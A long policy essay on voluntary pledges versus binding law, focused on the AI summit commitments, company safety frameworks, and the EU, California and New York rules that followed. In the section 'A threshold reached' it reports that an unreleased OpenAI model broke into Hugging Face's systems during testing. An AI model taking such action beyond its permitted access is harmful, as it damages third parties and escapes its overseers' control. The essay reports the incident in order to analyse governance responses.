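The officials' answers are the most worrying for anyone who hopes a pledge will lead to a law, because officials are supposed to be able to tell a modest programme from an adequate one, even if voters don't follow the issue closely. However, the participants answered immediately after reading a short description that nobody contradicted. In a real dispute, campaigners would say that the promises were weak and that companies had broken earlier ones, and a new accident could revive support for a law within days.

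Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements can raise support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect varied with people's political orientation. Their two studies looked at politically contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. An announcement might persuade people that the problem deserves a law, or it might make them think a law is unnecessary.

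The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies had already chosen to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programme. A pledge could easily increase support for the first kind of law and reduce it for the second. For example, if cage-free eggs are practical for a large restaurant chain, a law requiring them seems reasonable, but a law going much further may seem excessive.

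This would also fit the history of pledges that became binding. When the European Union's voluntary code on arms exports became a binding common position, governments' duties stayed much the same. A pledge might make some law more likely but a demanding law less likely. Whether that should be called displacement depends on how much the demanding law was needed. If pledges do have this effect, the people who draft them have more influence than their non-binding status suggests, because they may be setting the most that a later law will require.

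### Soft law against hard law

Governments, too, can use soft law to weaken binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with an existing agreement often promote new texts "designed to obfuscate and undermine" it. Most scholars had treated soft law and binding rules either as alternatives or as steps towards the same goal. States that are sure of their interests and have enough support will seek a new treaty. Those that lack the support settle for a declaration or guidelines, which they can cite against the treaty they dislike.

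Shaffer and Pollack expect this mainly where powerful states disagree about who should benefit and who should bear the burden, and where several international bodies cover the same subject. Each side then takes the issue to the body most likely to favour its position. Weaker states do the same when the powerful ones agree. Developing countries, for example, have moved negotiations on intellectual property to organisations closer to their own interests.

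Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. American farmers wanted to export them, but the EU stopped approving new varieties in 1998. World trade rules require governments to base food safety restrictions on a scientific risk assessment, and use the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations food standards body, as a benchmark. European officials wanted those standards to allow for precaution when the science was uncertain, and American officials resisted. Since a voluntary standard could now affect a trade case, both sides bargained over it almost as hard as they would over a treaty. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU, mainly because of its delays in approving products, and avoided deciding whether the foods were safe.

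Shaffer and Pollack conclude that such contests can damage both soft and binding law. Officials lose the informal setting in which they could share information and change their minds, and the binding rules become less predictable. But they do not think the contests are always regrettable, since the contests can make decision-makers in one area of law take account of another.

When a pledge displaces a binding rule after a crisis, that rule usually does not exist yet, so this argument applies only indirectly. It still suggests that a powerful state has good reason to offer a pledge when other states propose a binding rule it opposes.

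### When the alternative was no agreement

Defenders of pledges reply that a pledge cannot displace a law that would never have passed. Governments that refused the migration compact even as a pledge are unlikely to have ratified it as a treaty. The space code also failed, even though it was not binding.

The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety is a harder case because the parties adopted it in place of a binding amendment that Switzerland had proposed. But the amendment would probably have changed very little, because its opponents could have refused to ratify it.

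This reply is less persuasive when one parliament could have acted alone, as Germany's did on supply chains. When companies sign a pledge while a legislature is considering a bill, the realistic alternative to the pledge may well be that bill, so the possibility that the pledge displaces law deserves more serious attention.

The economic model also counts against the claim that a voluntary pledge was the only possible outcome. Companies have no reason to buy off campaigners who have no chance of getting a law, so an expensive voluntary offer suggests that somebody thought a law was likely. A cheap offer is much weaker evidence of this, since the publicity alone may be worth the cost.

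### Signs that separate a first step from displacement

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a pledge, but some evidence about its effect is available on the day of signing, and some within a few years.

| What to look at | Suggests a first step | Suggests displacement |
|---|---|---|
| A date for negotiating binding rules | The Earth Summit asked for a binding procedure on chemical imports by 2000 | The Vienna Declaration asked only for reports at future meetings |
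| Outside monitoring | Germany surveyed companies and had agreed to legislate if too few complied | Responsible Care relied on self-assessment until the 2000s |
| Who signed | The platforms that had carried the Christchurch video joined the Christchurch Call | The states accused of the 2017 cyberattacks stayed out of the Paris Call |
| What governments say about future law | UNEP's council ordered treaty talks when it approved the Cairo Guidelines | The IAEA's members declared that their procedure for the radioactive sources code set no precedent |
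| What signatories do next | Arms-exporting countries wrote the EU code's criteria into their own laws | France blocked the binding version of the same code for years |

A deadline is useful because people can point out when governments miss it, but governments can extend it, as they did with the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. A deadline matters more when a missed target leads to legislation, as it did in Germany, than when it leads only to a review.

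Outside monitoring makes a pledge harder to break unnoticed and produces the evidence a legislature needs if the pledge fails. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders" who can examine a company's performance and impose sanctions. They compare Responsible Care with the US nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which could count on a federal regulator to act against a plant that ignored it. Monitoring by members alone can weaken the case for a law, since a high reported rate of compliance is a good argument against one.

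The list of signatories is the easiest sign to misread. A pledge that omits the actors who caused the crisis is unlikely to solve the problem, but Malhotra and colleagues found that a programme reduces support for strict rules most when nearly every company joins, even if it requires little of them. Full participation is therefore reassuring only if the promises are demanding. When a whole industry signs within weeks, a useful check is whether any of the companies will have to change what they do.

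Readers can check a pledge's wording on future law immediately, though it too can mislead. A statement that the text is not binding is no evidence of what its drafters want later. A sentence that calls the voluntary approach sufficient, or asks governments not to regulate while companies carry it out, is much stronger evidence. So is the absence of any reference to binding rules in a text adopted while a legislature or treaty conference was considering them.

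The best evidence of signatories' intentions is what they lobby for after the pledge, because lobbying takes money and political influence. This evidence also takes the longest to appear, and much of the lobbying happens in private. Public statements are a poor substitute, since a company can support regulation in general while opposing every bill that would apply to it, or support a weak law to avoid a stronger one. It is more useful to compare the pledge with the company's position on a specific bill. If the company opposes a law that would require only what it has already promised, it probably valued the freedom to break the promise.

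## What the AI summits promised and what companies did

The pledges that governments and AI companies made from 2023 onwards followed a warning, whereas most of the pledges described so far followed an event that had killed people or caused damage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pace of progress in AI alarmed some of the people responsible for it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

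Governments had no accident report and no victims making claims, and experts disagreed about how real the danger was. Abbott and Snidal list such uncertainty as one reason for choosing soft law. The companies also knew far more about the technology than officials did, so some of the most important promises began as company policies.

### Eight promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, trace how the first of these voluntary codes grew. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Joe Biden's administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

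1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders (known as "red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. help people recognise audio and images made by AI;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
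7. do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would start immediately, but the text set no deadlines. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised very little. The White House changed the wording for the September signatories to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

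Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, which suggests that the commitments were a first step towards law more than a replacement for it. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place.

### The Bletchley Declaration

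Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a political declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through accident or misuse. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country.

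The Bletchley Declaration included a plan to meet again, but no other deadline and no procedure for reviewing what governments did. The work that started around it had more influence. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, which has continued since the prime minister who founded it left office. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Anthony Downs had expected bodies that governments create while public attention is high to last.

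### What the companies promised in Seoul

The second summit produced the most demanding text of the series. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government added further signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025.

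Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it tests for, where its limits lie and what it does when a model reaches them. The Seoul text covers only frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Under it, a company should:

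- assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough.

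The last point ends with the strongest commitment in any of the summit texts. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches one of the "High" thresholds if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can still release such a model, but only after adding safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" threshold covers more serious capabilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

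The Seoul commitments specify what a company's framework must contain but leave nearly everything else to the company. The company chooses its own thresholds (ideally with advice from its government), tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in these judgements, but it may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or whose release would increase the risk.

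Governments were supposed to narrow this discretion. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. They did not agree on any in Paris.

### From severe risk to adoption and access

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its political declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI had 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain did not sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government wanted the declaration to include more practical detail on global governance and give more attention to national security.

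Both countries came back a year later at India's AI Impact Summit, where the United States, China, the EU and the UK all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Its seven pillars include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and job skills. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) initially reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and found no concrete commitments in the text. The total later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

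Companies signed a separate text in New Delhi. A consultancy briefing, DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam among the signatories. They promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, as evidence of its effects on jobs and skills, and to test models in more languages. They signed nothing there about stopping a dangerous model. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two promises "a pair of safety commitments", though only the second has much to do with safety. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the language-testing promise as the first of its kind, won after years of work by language researchers. It addresses a weakness in current safeguards, which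 can work in English but fail in languages with less training data.

| Text | Signatories | Main promise | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models, protect weights, report publicly | None | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study severe risks together and develop national policies | None | Nobody |
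| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks stay above its thresholds | February 2025, for the framework | The companies themselves |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and organisations | Make AI inclusive, open and safe | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than 90 countries and organisations | Cooperate voluntarily on access, growth and trustworthy AI | None | Nobody |

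The change of subject has several plausible causes. Hosts set the agenda, and India had more to gain from cheap access to AI than from restraints on models that other countries were building. The number of governments also roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which made it harder to agree on a demanding text. Politics in Washington had changed too, and no AI disaster had occurred to keep severe risks at the top of the agenda, so public interest could fade as Downs described. Companies still addressed severe risks in their safety frameworks, however, and some legislatures began to require those frameworks.

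Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is more prominent than it was in New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the aim as partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with a lasting effect. The government did not propose a review of how companies had kept their earlier promises. By the time of the summit, there will also be newer promises to review, including the September 2026 accord described in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) and the Élysée's *Paris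 Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that November.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept the White House commitments, which no government had arranged to do. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that each company had met each one. They used only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

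Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company could do what it had promised and publish nothing, and only the sixth commitment required public reports. The low score for protecting weights is especially hard to interpret, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some of the 11 companies largely do not develop their own models, so they had little to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

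The scores could also be too high. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so they could include steps that the first signatories took before making any promises. The record of the Nuclear Security Summits has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the commitments caused the actions they found. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

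Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six places went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were then the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The scoring method probably explains part of their lead, because two indicators concern whether a company shares information through a forum. The six are also among the largest developers and have more staff to test models and write reports.

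### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 20 signatories and 12 published frameworks in the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It listed frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies. It listed none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

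Even so, the Seoul commitments probably changed what some companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the pledge did not cause those. The other nine came later, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. A fixed date and a public occasion seem to have prompted companies to act, much as the nuclear summits prompted Ukraine. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually anyway, but all three are unlikely to have published in the same ten days by chance.

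Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that month that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it. The easiest part to compare is the promise to stop. METR recorded which frameworks contain conditions for halting the development of a model, its deployment, or both:

| Conditions for halting | Companies, December 2025 |
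|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

The Seoul text mentions both, but only half of the published frameworks covered them. Three companies, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, had not defined capability thresholds in METR's sense. The lack of such thresholds does not by itself prove a breach, because the Seoul text allows other kinds, such as estimates of risk.

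*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 frameworks in more detail and was harsher. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Each of those practices had already been adopted by at least one company, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The frameworks' wording was often so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

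### Late and missing reports

In 2025 people outside the companies began to accuse them of breaking specific promises, usually the one about publishing safety information. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on its safety about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

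OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4, but it did not publish the model's safety report until August. xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework by the Paris summit, and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

The Seoul text does not settle any of these disputes. It calls for public transparency but sets no deadline, and it does not define when an experimental release counts as deployment. It defines a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the developer is usually the first to judge whether its own model does. Google and OpenAI could therefore defend themselves without admitting they had broken a promise. The parliamentarians could have complained in public without a pledge, but the written commitment gave them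 something to quote.

### The promise to stop

The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be contained is the most demanding, because a company that kept it might have to hold back its best product while competitors sold theirs. It is also the promise that leading companies have since weakened.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, five days after governments met in New Delhi to adopt their declaration, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which has no such commitment. Williams and Freund explain the change and the arguments over it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

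Anthropic's main reason was competition. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one company stops while the rest continue, the others take the lead and the risk may not fall. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also thought the old policy gave its staff a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, if admitting it would trigger a pause.

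The old promise was weaker than many people assumed. From its second version, the policy started from strict safeguards but allowed Anthropic to lower them if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Now the company starts from more modest safeguards and will add stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Protection of model weights against theft by governments, for example, has become a recommendation to the whole industry.

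Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added ways for outsiders to follow its decisions. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report would cover public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and give the company's reasons for going ahead with them. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still have substantial reservations. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will probably cause less trouble. Anthropic also still mostly judges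 itself, and other companies could cite its example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

It is unclear whether version 3.0 is compatible with the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the authority to decide. Signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But the sentence about not developing or deploying a model makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that the text allows it to set its own thresholds.

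In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. By METR's count, these were four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both development and deployment. The index did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

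The same reviewers found improvements. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its own systems, and Meta's includes provisions on loss of control. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, five companies published fuller frameworks, though some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one.

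Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the index's publisher campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add the controls they need. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

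Anthropic's reason for its decision recalls Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which a few players who held back discouraged the rest. If Anthropic is right, more pledges of this kind will not help, because each company will keep its promise to stop only while it expects the others to keep theirs. A law that applied to all the companies would remove that problem, at least within one country. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for such a law.

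### A threshold reached

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the situation that the Seoul commitments were written for. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

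According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest new training run on hold. It also made constant monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power, which is a lot for a company that is short of it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

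On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI set out the stronger safeguards it would need before release. The Seoul text permits release if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

This is the best evidence so far that a safety framework can make a company do something expensive. OpenAI would not have announced that its product was dangerous if nobody took the framework seriously. However, the break-in would have been a reason to slow down even without a framework, and OpenAI alone judged whether its new safeguards were sufficient. In the same month, it also began to rewrite the framework, arguing that the document, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it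 was building.

The Seoul signatories had promised to give this work "sufficient resources". In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that a month earlier OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). None of the summit texts gives outsiders the right to check which account is correct.

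## Which AI pledges have become law

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents that would help settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's risk team. California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In all three places, companies have or will soon have legal duties that resemble promises they had already made. Governments have made much less progress in binding one another. Their only treaty on AI, completed by the Council of Europe in 2024, is not yet in force.

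### Europe's binding duties and voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Anyone who offers one in Europe must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

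EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, so its duties did not come from those commitments. The companies' own practices had more influence on the code of practice published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code because the Act gives little detail on how to test a model or what protection is adequate. The code's safety chapter calls for a "Safety and Security Framework", much like the documents Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written before the Seoul summit.

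The code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) explains that it creates no legal obligations of its own. But a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The same article reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

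*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments a year earlier but refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act.

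Parts of the code are more specific than anything in the summit texts. In Seoul, companies promised "sufficient resources" for safety work. The code's Commitment 8 specifies that they should assign four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives this commitment a close reading that summit declarations rarely receive. It uses the methods lawyers apply to statutes, including examining the ordinary meaning of words, and ends with a checklist.

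The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that models already on the market then have until 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

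The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the heads of government in the European Council to ensure that the rules are fully enforced, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties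 still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone further than the companies' promises by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

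In the findings that open *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature stated that major developers had voluntarily made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators therefore modeled the law on the voluntary practice and acted because developers had adopted it unevenly. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, so it also had people working for it when no disaster was in the news.

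SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework, follow it and update it every year. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the company's own framework.

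SB 53 would settle some of the arguments that the Seoul text left open in 2025. It defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing, so whether GPT-4.1 was one would have depended on that figure rather than on OpenAI's judgement. It also requires a developer to publish its safety report by the day it deploys the model, which Google did not do with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might still have had a defence, because the law does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment.

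New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version copies California's two tiers, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York went further than California in one respect, by giving its financial regulator broad power to write more detailed rules. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

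| | Voluntary texts of 2023 and 2024 | EU AI Act and code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Tests for severe risks | Test, by the company's own methods | Required by the Act, with methods in the code | Follow the tests described in the framework and publish a summary | As in California |
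| Serious incidents | Share information about risks | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No promise | Confidential channel to the AI Office | Protection for staff who work on severe risks | No provision of its own |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the threshold | In the code, and the Commission can order a model off the market | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it |
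| Maximum penalty | None | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The promise that did not become law in America

The laws add duties that the companies had not promised, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and, in California, protection for whistleblowers. This suggests that a pledge does not set an upper limit on what a later law will require. But neither American law has an equivalent of the strongest promise in the Seoul text, to stop if a model's risks cannot be contained. Legislators had tried twice to enact a version of it, in the vetoed SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act before it was amended.

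California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework says it will pause must do so or risk a penalty, but it may remove that commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties in the Singapore experiment had the same weakness. As one would expect, the 2026 AI Safety Index found fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but weaker commitments to pause. Competition probably explains the weaker commitments at least as well as the law does, since Anthropic gave it as its reason.

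Europe's code includes a version of the promise in the Seoul commitments. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. The Commission can disagree and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, a power nobody had under the Seoul commitments.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The organisation began studying the idea in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the convention was not a response to a crisis.

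*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces how the convention's text became weaker. The preparatory committee favoured broad principles because detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and because states would accept principles more readily. The first public drafts applied to public and private actors alike and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of decisions. Negotiators removed both provisions in the July 2023 draft. Critics blamed the United States, which took part as a non-member, but its influence is hard to establish because the states' positions are confidential.

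The final text of the Council of Europe's convention, published in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), requires states to make sure that AI used by them, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must have procedures to assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each state reports on its progress within two years and appoints its own independent overseer. States settle disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

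For other private companies, a state has only to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova points out that these may include voluntary measures, according to the official explanatory report. A government could therefore try to meet its duty under the world's only AI treaty by relying on a voluntary code. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine to take other measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

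The convention's exemptions are wide. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption". Stoyanova defends the general wording of the duties, though not the exemptions. She argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because courts have to read them together with existing human rights law, and that the convention's principles could help develop that law.

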